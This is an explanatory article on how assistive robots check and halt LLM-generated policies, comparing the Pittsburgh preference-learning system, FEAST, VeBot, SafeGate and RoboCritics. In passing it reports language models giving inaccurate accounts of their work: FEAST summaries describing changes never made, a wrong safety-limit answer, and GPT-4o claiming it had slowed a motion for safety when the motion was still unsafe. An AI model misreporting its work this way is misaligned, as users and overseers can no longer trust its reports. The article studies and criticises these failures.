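# When automatically generated robot policies fail their checks: halting and human review in assistive robotics

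## What does it mean for an assistive robot to halt and flag a policy for review?

A physically assistive robot gives a disabled person physical help with daily tasks such as eating, dressing or fetching objects. Its *policy* is the set of rules that determine what it does in each situation, such as how fast it approaches the user, how far away it stops and how often it announces its next move. In some recent research systems, a large language model (a program that produces text or code from written instructions) turns the user's own words into these rules. Language models make mistakes, so the system automatically checks the rules before the robot uses them. If no version passes, the system can *halt*, meaning it puts no new policy into use, and *flag* the case for a person to examine.

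Suppose a woman with a spinal cord injury uses a wheelchair and has a robot that fetches things from her kitchen counter. She says it comes too close, too fast. A language model writes new rules to make the robot approach slowly and stop further away, but one rule doesn't set a speed when the robot is carrying nothing. The system has the model produce ten versions, and the check finds a fault like this in every one. Someone then has to decide what the robot should do the next time she wants a plate.

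The woman is hypothetical, but *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) describes a real system from the University of Pittsburgh that turns remarks like "that scared me, it's too fast!" into IF/THEN rules. If none of ten versions earns a perfect score, the system "halts and flags the policy for human review". The paper does not specify who the human is, what they should look at, or what the robot does in the meantime.

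### What the robots do, and for whom

*Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2024) reviewed 87 papers on the subject. Most of the work concerned getting around, feeding, and picking up and putting down objects. The intended users were mainly people with motor impairments, people who are blind or have low vision, and older adults. *Control Without Control* (2026) lists scratching an itch, eating, opening a door and getting dressed among the everyday tasks for which many people with reduced motor function depend on a caregiver.

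Devin Hamilton, who has cerebral palsy and quadriplegia, uses a robotic arm attached to his wheelchair to eat, shave, brush his teeth and open cabinets without an aide. *Court ruling provides robotic arm as device for Webster man with quadriplegia* (Craig, 2026) reported that such an arm can cost more than $50,000 and that Hamilton needed a court ruling after the state refused to pay. He steers the arm with a joystick, so he decides each movement and there is little policy for anyone to check. Rules start to matter when a robot moves on its own, and robots that do this well have barely reached people's homes. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) described the search for a home robot that is both helpful and lifelike as "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer.

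No single policy suits everyone. A user with a spinal cord injury may need the robot to keep its distance so that it does not hit the wheelchair, and may need it to approach slowly to feel secure. Other people want the opposite. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a robot arm that helps people eat and drink, reports 46 kinds of adjustment request from interviews with 21 people who need help at meals. One wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head. Another had a tracheostomy, a breathing tube through the neck, and had to eat slowly. A third pointed out that abilities change as a disease progresses, so settings that fit today may not fit next year. Preferences can also depend on who else is at the table. One user asked the arm to draw back after every bite because it stood between her and the person she was talking to.

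Finding out what somebody wants takes effort, and many of these users have little to spare. Shankar and colleagues tried three methods with ten adults with paralysis, who watched videos of a robot working in a kitchen. Comparing settings two at a time would have taken 153 comparisons, and participants completed about 41 before a 30-minute cut-off. Commenting freely took just over six minutes. A common measure of this burden is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. During a task or just afterwards, people rate its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance. The six ratings combine into an overall score that is useful for comparing tasks, but Hart (2006), the scale's creator, saw no agreed "redline" at which workload becomes too high in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*.

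Free comments were less of a burden than paired comparisons on all six ratings. An ordinary questionnaire was rated close to free comments and took two minutes less, but somebody has to write a new one for every new robot and task. So the language model's main advantages are convenience and flexibility, but the rules it produces may be wrong.

### Candidates, verifiers and their errors

Each of the ten rule sets in the opening case is a *candidate*, a generated version of a policy that has not yet passed or failed its checks. The *verifier* is whatever checks a candidate automatically. It can be a fixed program, a formal proof tool, a simulation of the robot, or another language model that scores candidates against written criteria, called an *LLM judge*. The *pass mark* is the score or condition that a candidate must meet, which for the woman's robot is a perfect score. The *attempt limit*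 is the number of candidates or repairs that the system tries before it stops, which in this case is ten.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. Suppose one of the ten candidates is well formed but slows the robot when it drives away from the woman instead of when it approaches. A verifier that checks only form, as the Pittsburgh judge does, will pass it. After this *false acceptance*, the robot keeps frightening her while everyone believes the problem is fixed. A *false rejection* occurs if another candidate does exactly what she asked, but the verifier treats a clumsy phrase in it as a broken rule. If the rejection leads to a halt, she waits unnecessarily and a reviewer spends time on a fault that doesn't exist.

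A system with this design halts only after it rejects ten candidate policies, but it needs only one to pass, so a single false acceptance can put a flawed policy into use.

A halt also doesn't identify the cause of the failure. The language model may have failed to express a reasonable request as rules, as happened with the woman, whose request for a slower robot wasn't dangerous. The verifier may have rejected sound candidates. Or the user may have asked for something the robot can't safely do, such as moving an arm faster than its permitted top speed. The first problem calls for better rules and the second for a better check. In the third case, somebody has to explain to the user why the answer is no. If the flag reports only that the checks failed, the reviewer has to work out which of these happened.

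### Three moments at which a system can defer

*Deferral* means handing a decision to a person instead of acting automatically. It can happen before a new policy goes into use, when a user asks for a change, or in the middle of a physical task, and "stop" means something different in each case.

**Before a new policy goes into use.** In the opening case, the Pittsburgh system works offline. The user watches the robot perform a task under default settings and comments on it, and the software writes the policy afterwards. The robot isn't moving at that point, so halting means withholding the new policy, and a reviewer could take an hour or a week without leaving the arm stopped partway through a task. But the woman still needs her plate, and until someone has looked at the case, the robot either keeps the settings that frightened her or stays parked.

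When a user asks for a change, which may happen halfway through a meal, the robot already has a working policy. In FEAST, the user types or speaks the request, and a language model translates it into new settings. If the result has the wrong form, the software re-prompts the model up to three times. If the change fails the safety check, the software refuses it and reports the failure to the user. Halting therefore means rejecting the change and keeping the old settings. The diner becomes the reviewer by default, and can rephrase the request, ask the system about its current behaviour, or accept the existing settings.

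Changes that pass their checks also need to be reversible. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for adjustments such as approach distance, with clear controls to reset, pause or review them.

**In the middle of a physical task**, halting means that the arm stops moving or draws back. The trigger is an *off-nominal event*, anything in the user, the robot or the surroundings that does not go to plan. Nanavati and colleagues found feeding and shaving robots that stop when they detect an unexpected force, a wince or an unusual sound. They also found that users want to be able to stop the robot themselves at any time, with an emergency button within reach or, for a robot that guides a blind person, by letting go of it. After a stop, the user may be able to steer the robot by hand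 and decide when it carries on. Some robots can also ask a question and wait for the answer, and each question adds to the *querying workload*, the mental and physical effort of responding to requests for help. Decisions at this stage have to be made within seconds, and standing still is not always safe, for example when the robot is holding a fork at somebody's mouth.

A flawed policy that the verifier accepted may cause a robot arm to stop halfway through lunch weeks later. But a mid-task stop is poor evidence on its own that the policy was bad, because a coughing fit or a cat on the table can interrupt even a faultless policy.

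### Who could review a flagged case

Researchers have paid less attention to who should review a halted policy than to the robots themselves. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) surveys care robots built on language models and similar systems. Most of these robots help by talking, and physical help remains comparatively underexplored. Few of the studies it covers systematically report how caregivers or clinicians should step in when the system is uncertain. The reviewer could be the user, a family member or paid caregiver, an occupational therapist, an engineer, or a remote operator.

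The **user** knows what felt wrong and whether a proposed change would fix it. Severe paralysis need not impair that judgement. Shankar and colleagues' participants averaged 48.1 out of 91 on the physical part of a standard independence scale and 33.9 out of 35 on the cognitive part. But the researchers had recruited people who could speak or type and were comfortable giving feedback, and other users may find it much harder. Users may also be unable to spot a fault in a rule for a situation that has not come up yet. Halting also makes the user wait, and one person whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed disliked the idea of pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen, because it felt like losing control.

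A **family member or paid caregiver** knows the routines of the house and can tell a bad day from a good one. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture* (2026) reports a study of dementia care using a robot that only talks. Caregivers' knowledge of residents' cognitive ups and downs, past traumas and daily habits shaped when the robot should start, pause or redirect a conversation. The same knowledge would probably help in judging how a robot should approach someone, but this is an inference.

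An **occupational therapist** is a clinician who helps people manage everyday activities despite illness or disability. Therapists are trained to look for the reason behind a difficulty, such as whether a user wants a slower robot because her movement is limited or because she does not feel safe. Three therapists rated the finished Pittsburgh policies for physical risk and for fit with what each user had said. Another tried out FEAST, inventing ten realistic scenarios and adjusting the robot to each. Both exercises used working systems. Finding out why ten candidate policies failed is a different task and may require reading the rules themselves.

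The **engineer** can read the rules. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) lists the skills robot programming requires beyond ordinary programming, including path planning, kinematics (the geometry of how the robot's joints move), control theory and computer vision. Healthcare workers usually have little or no background in programming or robotics. An engineer would spot the missing speed setting in the woman's rules at once, but could not tell from the code how close is too close for her.

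A **remote operator** controls the robot from a distance, usually watching through its cameras. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe clinicians and carers in this role. The operator sees what is happening now and, unlike the others, can move the robot from another building, but may never have met the person in front of the robot.

Who is available to help depends a good deal on where the user lives. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe residential care as a setting where staff are usually on site, follow set procedures for reporting problems, and have some access to technical support. A private home has no formal staff. Relatives often handle setup and troubleshooting, carers may visit infrequently, and technical help is mostly remote. If the woman whose robot is too fast lives alone, she may be the only person there when the system flags her policy.

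## How does such a system generate a policy, check it and decide to halt?

In the Pittsburgh system, a language model first interprets what the user said and then turns that interpretation into small decision trees, which a second language model checks. Shankar and colleagues built the system around a kitchen task in which a wheeled robot with one arm brings objects to the user. The system adjusts three parameters: how fast the robot moves, how often it announces what it is doing, and how far from the user it stops. Each parameter has a few allowed values, such as low, medium and high for speed.

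### From a remark to a set of rules

The system starts with the user's background from an intake interview, including diagnosis, mobility aids and ways of using technology. It also has the list of parameters with their allowed values, a transcript of the user's comments, and a description of the task in phases, such as driving to the counter and picking up a plate.

Before any setting is chosen, the first model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts what the user said under the headings of the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, a standard scheme that therapists use to describe a person's abilities, surroundings and habits. For instance, if a user complains that having the robot on the left side feels unsafe, the model files this under the person's values and beliefs, as a matter of feeling safe. Its instructions forbid it to infer a diagnosis.

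The model uses this profile to write what Shankar and colleagues call *beliefs*. A belief gives a default value for a parameter, any exceptions in IF/THEN form, and a reason. For a user who has had a stroke, a belief might set the stopping distance to medium by default and to high when the robot approaches from the side, because the user dislikes having it in their personal space. The model works through the task phase by phase and carries its earlier beliefs forward. These short steps are meant to keep it from confusing variables or losing track of what came before, as language models tend to do over a long text.

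Next, the model converts the beliefs into one decision tree per parameter. A tree is a series of yes/no questions, and each path through it ends in a value such as "speed = low". The trees do not include the reasons for these values, so someone who reviews only the trees can see that the robot must stop further away on one side, but not that the user feels unsafe there.

The trees only choose among the allowed values. Ordinary robot software carries out the movements and keeps them within the machine's physical limits. A bad tree can therefore set the highest allowed speed at the worst moment, but it can't exceed that speed.

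### Ten candidates and a perfect score

A language model's output can vary between runs, so the system repeats the process ten times to produce ten candidates, each a set of three trees. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then acts as the LLM judge. The researchers chose a judge from another developer because models can be biased towards output from their own model family.

The judge receives the trees without the user's remarks, and its instructions tell it to ignore the clinical reasoning. It scores each tree on three criteria:

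- **Atomic conditions:** each question asks about exactly one thing that the robot can observe.
- **Distinct branches:** each question has a separate path for yes and for no.
- **Valid closed logic:** every path ends in one of the allowed values.

A tree with no violations of a criterion scores 5 on it. One violation gives 4, two give 3, three give 2, and four or more give 1. The total for a candidate Π is the sum over its trees π and the criteria c:

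$$S(\Pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \sum_{c=1}^{3} \text{Judge}(\pi_j, c)$$

With three trees and three criteria, there are nine scores, so a perfect total is 45. The system selects the candidate with the highest total, or the one it generated first if several tie. If none of the ten reaches 45, it halts and flags the policy.

Together, these rules mean that only a candidate with a perfect score of 45 can go into use, and that the system always selects the earliest one. It could therefore stop generating as soon as it found a perfect score. Differences among lower scores don't affect the outcome, since a candidate with 44 fails just as one with 20 does.

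The tie rule also does not account for differences in how perfect candidates would treat the user. Suppose the third candidate for the woman in the opening case slows the robot all the time, and the fifth slows it only when it comes towards her. If the first two candidates failed and both of these score 45, she gets the third, even if she would have preferred the fifth.

### A tree that passes and a tree that fails

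Here is a speed tree for the same woman, who wants the robot to approach slowly:

```
Is the robot moving towards the user?
   yes -> speed = low
   no  -> Is the robot carrying an object?
             yes -> speed = medium
             no  -> speed = high
```

Each question is about one observable thing and has a yes branch and a no branch, and all three paths through the tree end in an allowed value. The tree therefore scores 5 on each of the three criteria, for a total of 15. If the trees for announcements and stopping distance also score 15, the candidate reaches the required 45 and can go into use.

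Now a version with two faults:

```
Is the robot moving towards the user and carrying an object?
   yes -> speed = low
   no  -> Is the robot carrying an object?
             yes -> speed = medium
             no  -> (no value)
```

The tree loses a point for atomic conditions because its opening question tests two conditions at once, and another for closed logic because its last path ends without a speed. Its scores are 4, 5 and 4, so the candidate can't get above 43 and fails.

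The faults are worse in combination. When the robot approaches the woman with an empty gripper, the kind of approach she complained about, the answer to the first question is no because the robot isn't carrying anything. The answer to the second is also no, and the tree supplies no speed. Depending on how its software treats a missing value, the robot might use a default, keep its last speed or not move. If "low" and "high" were swapped in the tree without these faults, the robot would rush at her, but the tree would still score 15.

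Because the trees are in a fixed data format, an ordinary program could check two of the three criteria exactly, namely that each question has two branches and that each path ends in an allowed value. The third, that no question contains two conditions, requires some understanding of language. Shankar and colleagues chose an LLM judge because conditions written in everyday language are hard to verify mathematically, but that reason applies mainly to the wording of the questions.

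A correct fixed check works no matter how unreliable the model is. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a validator that lets a robot execute only valid plans, however often GPT-4 proposes invalid ones. An LLM judge can't guarantee this because it also makes mistakes.

### What a one-point error does

The researchers measured the judge's mistakes by deliberately damaging 360 policies, so that they knew the correct score for each, and comparing those scores with the judge's. The judge scored 349 of the 360 correctly (96.94%), with a mean error of 0.0306 points.

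That mean error equals the share of wrong scores (11/360 = 0.0306). Each wrong score must therefore have been off by exactly one point, since any larger error would have raised the mean.

Because the pass mark is a perfect score of 45, a one-point error by the judge can reverse the verdict. If the judge reports a violation that isn't there, a flawless candidate scores 44 and fails. If it misses a candidate's only violation, a policy that should score 44 gets 45 and can go into use. The same one-point error on a five-point scale would be mostly harmless if the scores were used only to rank candidates.

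This rough estimate assumes that each of the nine scores independently has a 3.06% chance of being wrong. The judge would then score a flawless candidate correctly on all nine about 76% of the time (0.9694⁹), so roughly one flawless candidate in four would fail. A candidate with a single violation passes only if the judge misses that violation and scores everything else correctly, which would happen at most about 2.4% of the time (0.0306 × 0.9694⁸).

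On these assumptions, the strict pass mark rejects many sound candidates and lets few flawed ones through. The system can tolerate the rejections because it has ten candidates, and one may still pass.

The assumptions may well be wrong. An overall accuracy figure doesn't separate invented violations from overlooked ones, and a judge that erred only by overlooking violations would never reject a flawless candidate. Errors may also cluster, for example if the judge misreads the same awkward phrase in all ten candidates. The 96.94% figure is GPT-5.1's accuracy on this kind of tree, so a developer who used another judge would have to measure that judge's accuracy.

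### How the people in the study rated the policies

The ten participants had partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. Seven were women, and the average age was 45. The videos showed a wheelchair-accessible kitchen from the user's viewpoint and from overhead. In them, the robot drove and spoke on its own, while a person controlled the arm remotely so that it worked the same way each time. The task did not include feeding the user or handing them objects directly.

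Free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, against 4 minutes 10 seconds for the questionnaire. They scored slightly better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and how successful people felt, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant who was worn out by the paired comparisons immediately before. Without that person, the results on both scales reverse, so the study doesn't reliably distinguish the two methods.

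The free comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, with an average of 73. A person who says four words still gets three complete trees covering every phase of the task, so much of their content must come from the defaults and from what the model infers from the person's background. The judge gives such a policy the same 45 as one based on 200 words of detailed instructions.

The researchers also tested the steps before the judge. The mapping step carried all 42 beliefs correctly into the trees, which is a good result, but the sample is small. If the 42 tries were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Three occupational therapists with an average of six years' experience rated whether the model's clinical reasoning followed the framework's order, used its terms correctly and stayed close to what the user had said.

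Participants then rated the policies made from their own comments, answering questions about each of the three parameters, whether they would use the robot, and whether they understood what it would do. The paper reports 86.7% consensus among the users. Among the therapists, it reports 93.3% on the reasoning and 90.0% on the safety and fit of the finished policies.

These percentages measure how often ratings fell within one point of each other, not how favourable they were, so three therapists who all gave a policy 2 out of 5 would be in complete consensus. Shankar and colleagues do describe the ratings as favourable. The therapists' one criticism was that the policies don't adapt over time, for example by announcing less as the user grows more comfortable. The researchers left this out on purpose, because a model's predictions of future preferences may have no basis.

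None of these policies was run on a robot. Participants watched the default behaviour on video and then judged a set of rules, so the study did not test whether a "low" speed was slow enough when the robot was coming towards them. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave similar feedback on videos and on live robots when the task was simple. That supports using videos to collect the comments, but it is weaker support for the finished policies, which participants did not see in action even on video.

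### What the paper leaves open about halting

Shankar and colleagues don't report how often the system halted. Participants rated policies made from their own feedback, which suggests that halts were rare or absent, but ten participants are too few to estimate how often the system would halt in ordinary use.

The paper doesn't describe the review either, and the work involved would depend heavily on what the reviewer sees. Ten failed candidates contain thirty trees, and a reviewer told only that the policy failed would have to read them all. If the reviewer also had the judge's scores, they could open the tree where a candidate lost its only point and find the stray "and" within a minute or two. It is also unclear whether the reviewer may repair a tree, approve a candidate with 44 points, or only send the user back to give more feedback.

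### Fixed checks and a short list of edits

The language model has a much smaller role in FEAST, the Cornell mealtime robot. Engineers wrote and tested the robot's skills in advance as *behaviour trees*, which are branching plans for tasks such as picking up a bite or bringing a cup to the mouth. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only edits these trees. For picking up a bite, it can set the speed to low, medium or high, make the robot wait 5 to 100 seconds before continuing by itself, and turn a confirmation question on or off. One request can change several trees. For instance, asking the robot to move as fast as possible affects every skill with a speed setting.

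Fixed programs check each edit in two rounds. The first checks whether the edit has the right structure and names settings that exist. When the software re-prompts the model after a failure in this round, it includes what was wrong. The Pittsburgh system, by contrast, doesn't use the judge's findings to generate new candidates, so the tenth candidate can fail for the same reason as the first.

The other round concerns safety. A new value must lie within the range the researchers set for it. The model may add only three kinds of step to a tree: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retraction of the arm. It may add a retraction only at positions from which the researchers have tested that movement. A language model then writes the user a short summary of what changed and what didn't.

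FEAST uses a looser rule for custom gestures. A user who wants to signal with a gesture such as a head shake records three to five examples of it and three to five of other movements. GPT-4o then writes a small program to tell them apart. If the program gets an example wrong, GPT-4o generates another version, up to three times, and then the software keeps the best one. FEAST can therefore accept a program that has failed its test, whereas the Pittsburgh system would halt.

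In the home trial, a man with a spinal cord injury created two gestures this way, and the detector for each was 83.33% accurate. He used one of them, holding his mouth open for five seconds, so that the robot wouldn't mistake ordinary conversation for a sign that he was ready. An imperfect detector is easier to accept than an imperfect, untested rule because the interface shows the detector's accuracy and users can try the gesture with no utensil in the robot's grip before relying on it.

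Jenamani and colleagues compared the features of FEAST and two earlier feeding systems. They judged that FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 types of request from their interviews, while the earlier systems could handle 17 and 15. These counts describe what users can ask for. They don't measure how often requests work, though the paper's appendices give some evidence on this.

### What happened to 42 requests

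The home trial took place over five days in January 2025. Two people ate three meals each with the robot: the man with the spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis. Both were co-authors who had worked with the team since 2022. The occupational therapist who tried FEAST on ten invented scenarios was new to the system. The logs record 29 requests for a change from the two users and 13 from the therapist. Sorted by outcome, with a few borderline cases, they look like this:

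| Outcome | Two users at home | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or not recognised | 2 | 1 |
| Applied in part, with the failed part reported | 5 | 0 |
| Reported as done, but not what the user wanted | 4 | 2 |
| Reported as done, and broadly as asked | 18 | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 13 |

The software produces partial results because it checks edits one at a time. When the woman asked the robot to feed her as fast as it could, the software sped up drinks and mouth wiping but not the fork. It reported this to her, and she asked about the fork separately. An all-or-nothing rule like the Pittsburgh one would have given her no change. But partial changes can leave a user with a robot that behaves differently with a cup than with a fork.

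The six requests in the third row are false acceptances, at least from the user's point of view. In one case, the woman wanted to press a button to show that she had finished a sip, but the software also applied the button to bites and mouth wiping. She needed five requests and two questions to the system to get the combination she wanted, and succeeded only when she specified a method for each of the three tools. All the unwanted changes had passed the checks because a button is a valid setting for a fork.

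In another case, the error probably began with the speech recognition. The man wanted to remove the confirmation pages from his screen, but one of his requests reached the system as "Top show continue confirmation pages", with "top" presumably a mishearing of "stop". The software turned the pages on. He rephrased the request, and they went away.

The therapist had a similar problem that was harder to detect. She asked the robot to start bringing a bite without waiting for her to open her mouth. The summary said that the system would now do this, but the software had confused her request with one to remove a confirmation page. She rephrased it, and the same thing happened. She then asked directly whether she still had to open her mouth, and only then learned that she did. Her third wording worked. The woman at home could find her mistake by reading the summary, which correctly listed all three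 tools, but the therapist's summaries described a change that hadn't been made.

The software refused only one of her requests. She asked for the mouth wiper to come within 3 centimetres of her face, and it replied that this was outside the safety limits. When she asked how close the wiper could come, it answered 15 centimetres. She then asked for the wiper to come as close as possible, and the software accepted. But in the home trial it had set the distance for forks, drinks and wipes to 0.07, which is evidently 7 centimetres. Unless the limits changed between the two sessions, the answer of 15 was wrong. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that a language model also generates the explanations, which may contain errors.

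The therapist gave the system 5 out of 5 for success in all ten scenarios. This is a fair rating of the final outcomes, since each scenario ended with the robot doing roughly what she wanted, but it doesn't count the earlier failed attempts. The two users at home reported low workload on NASA-TLX, averaging 22 and 7 out of 100 against a reference value of 37. But they knew the system far better than an ordinary buyer would, and they still asked the researchers 20 questions over the six meals.

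The researchers stepped in 18 times during those meals, mostly for hardware faults and a web page that stopped responding. Two interventions concerned settings the user had tried to change. In one, she had asked for a 100-second wait before the robot continued by itself. The software reported that it had changed the setting for bites and drinks, but a bug kept the old value in one place, and a researcher had to enter the new one by hand.

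The other involved the safety limit. The woman had asked the robot to bring everything as close to her mouth as possible, and the software stopped at 7 centimetres, the nearest it was allowed to go. That was too far for her to take a bite, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6 centimetres. This is the closest either study comes to a person reviewing an automated check. The woman could tell that the limit was wrong for her, but she needed someone with access to the software to change it.

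## Which faults can automated checks find, and which pass unflagged?

An automated check compares a candidate policy with something the check's developers have supplied, such as a grammar, a written rule, a simulated room or a list of criteria. It can flag only faults that show up in that comparison. For example, a limit that held a fork 7 centimetres from a woman's mouth worked as programmed, but she couldn't take a bite.

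Suppose a stroke has left a man with a weak left arm, and he often fails to notice things on that side, as some stroke survivors do. He asks his robot to come to his good side. The language model gets the sides the wrong way round and writes this rule:

```
Is the robot handing over an object?
   yes -> approach side = left
   no  -> approach side = either
```

The tree is well formed, so a judge like the one in Pittsburgh should give it the top score. The robot would then hold out a mug of hot tea where he can't grip it and may not see it.

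### Fixed checks of format and allowed values

A fixed check is an ordinary program that compares the candidate with a grammar and a list of permitted values. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough one in VeBot, a system for household robots. A language model writes commands such as "forward 3" in a small language made for the purpose. The checker confirms that every word and number is valid and that each command has the right number of parts. It also looks for undefined variables, values outside their range, and commands that come too early, such as an order to drive somewhere before the robot has started building its map. It collects all the errors it finds in one pass and returns them to the model with line numbers and causes.

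If the checker has no bugs, every program it accepts has these properties, and the same program gets the same verdict every time. But "left" is a permitted value, so the man's rule passes. To reject it, the checker would need a record that his left side is weaker and a rule that connects this record to the approach side.

### Formal verification against written rules

Formal verification tests a candidate against such a rule in every situation that a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings allows. Developers often write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. The man's rule could be:

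$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{handover} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{at weaker side})$$

Here **G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "if ... then", and ¬ means "not". Whenever the robot hands something over, it must not be at his weaker side. If a verification tool is given this rule and told that his weaker side is the left, it would reject the tree and could show a sequence of events that breaks the rule.

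If a safety rule is mistranslated, a verification tool will prove that the robot obeys the wrong rule. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had language models translate safety requirements from everyday English into temporal logic, then tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference version. GPT-5 made no syntax errors, but 48.6% of its formulas had the wrong meaning. Its error rate was 0.8% for rules about the order of events and 63.4% for rules about states that must always or never occur, which is the type the man needs. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 got 17.8% and 15.6% wrong overall. Newer models may translate better.

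The proof also holds only if the surroundings behave as assumed. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to repair robot controllers after unexpected events, such as an obstacle moving into the robot's path. A formal tool checked whether the repaired controller could meet its written specification and, if not, reported the failed rule or goal to the model. Across 12 events with three runs each, the system found a verified repair within five rounds in 35 of 36 runs, compared with 26 without the formal feedback. But each repair was verified only under the specification's assumptions about the surroundings. If the man's rule defines his sides by the position of his table and he turns his wheelchair round, the robot can follow the rule and still arrive on the wrong side.

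In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found other gaps between proof and practice. The proof for one published safety filter applies to an exact mathematical function, but the experiments used a neural network that approximates the function, without the extra verification step that would extend the proof to the network. Formal tools can also cause false rejections. A tool that calculates everywhere a robot might go has to allow for error, so it may reject a safe movement.

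### Screening commands for missing information

Formal tools can enforce only rules that someone has written. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that uses a language model to list possible hazards and missing facts that matter for safety before the robot plans anything. The model receives the user's command, a description of the room, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. Its instructions forbid treating an unknown as harmless.

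A fixed program then rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers to a person if a critical fact is missing or a hazard has no match in a library of hand-written safety conditions. Otherwise it authorises the command.

If the man's profile mentions his weak left arm, the model could list spilled tea as a hazard. If the profile doesn't mention it, the model could list his arm strength as a critical unknown, and SafeGate would ask. Obi and colleagues tested this screening on 230 commands, along with two language models working alone and two systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check plans against written constraints:

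| System | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot defer |

SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, rejecting 96 and deferring on four. It also rejected two safe commands and deferred on four others. Accepting no unsafe commands is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The benchmark is also synthetic and comes from the same team as SafeGate.

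The last column matters most for the man, because a request to bring his tea is ambiguous if nobody has recorded which arm is weak. SafeGate flagged fewer than a third of the ambiguous commands for clarification. GPT-4o on its own flagged nearly all of them, but it also flagged almost half of the safe ones, and so many unnecessary questions would soon wear a user out. SafeGate did block all 30 simulated scenarios with hidden hazards, while SELP let through all ten of the scenarios in which a crucial fact was missing.

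SafeGate makes its final decision by fixed rules, but a language model lists the hazards. If the model's output omits the weak arm, SafeGate has no hazard or unknown to act on, so it authorises the command.

### Simulation and motion traces

Some faults appear only when the robot moves. A simulation runs the candidate in a virtual setting, and a motion trace records where each part of the robot was at each moment. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, built five automated "critics" that read such traces. They look for:

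- an arm that sweeps through too much of the workspace
- collisions and near-collisions between the gripper and objects
- joints that move too fast
- fast movement in the direction the gripper's fingers point, which could spear someone
- gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand.

Each critic returns "OK", a warning or an error, with a suggested remedy. The user can press a button to send the suggestion to GPT-4o, which rewrites the program.

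Kim and colleagues had 18 adults program a robot arm for three tabletop tasks, some with the critics and some without. The researchers scored each program out of 10, giving two points for each critic that found no problem and one for each that issued a warning. Average scores were higher with the critics than without them for recycling (6.78 versus 5.56) and sorting (6.67 versus 5.44). The average was also higher for preparing breakfast (5.56 versus 3.89), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The critics made no significant difference to workload, measured by NASA-TLX.

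The same five critics supplied both the advice and the scores. The study therefore shows that people who could see the complaints ended up with fewer of them, but it does not show that their programs were safer. Kim and colleagues had not compared the critics' verdicts with those of robotics experts. The improved programs also still had many faults, since a program that scores 7 must have drawn complaints from at least two critics.

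A separate test on the same tasks supports checking the movement itself. The researchers put the critics' rules into GPT-4o's instructions, along with an instruction to review its own code. It typically marked the program finished after two or three attempts, and the average score was 6.3. With the external critics, the system used all five attempts and averaged 7.7. GPT-4o's output often stated that the speed had been reduced for safety when the resulting motion was still unsafe. Neither approach reliably removed the gaps that could trap a hand.

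Participants also chose which critics to switch on, and a disabled critic can't flag faults. One participant ignored joint speed, assuming the robot would work behind a barrier. Another admitted applying the automatic fixes without studying them. An assistive robot has no barrier between it and the user, so its developers shouldn't make these checks optional.

A simulation's accuracy depends on its map of the room, which becomes outdated when furniture moves. VeBot therefore checks a program in stages. It approves commands up to the first one it can't yet check, lets the robot carry them out, and then uses what the robot has observed to check the next ones. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot drives to the nearest known point it can reach and looks again. If a command would cause a collision, VeBot sends the error back to the language model.

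Nie and colleagues tested VeBot with five language models on 35 simulated household tasks. It succeeded on more than 88% of the tasks with every model, while none of three other methods reached 60%. On 15 tasks with a real robot in a single room, VeBot succeeded on 12 with the smallest model and 14 with GPT-4o, while the best of the other methods succeeded on eight. VeBot's model wrote in the simplified language and the other methods' models wrote in Python, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checks.

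A program counted as successful in these tests if it ran without errors or failures within five rounds of repair. One group of tasks began with vague remarks such as "I am thirsty", and a program could succeed at that task without bringing anything the person wanted to drink.

A stricter test defines the intended result separately from the program. *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the success test before a model writes the program. For opening a drawer, the test is whether the drawer has moved far enough. This catches "false completions", in which the program reports success but fails the independent test. The method accepts a program only if at least one simulated run succeeds and none ends in a false completion.

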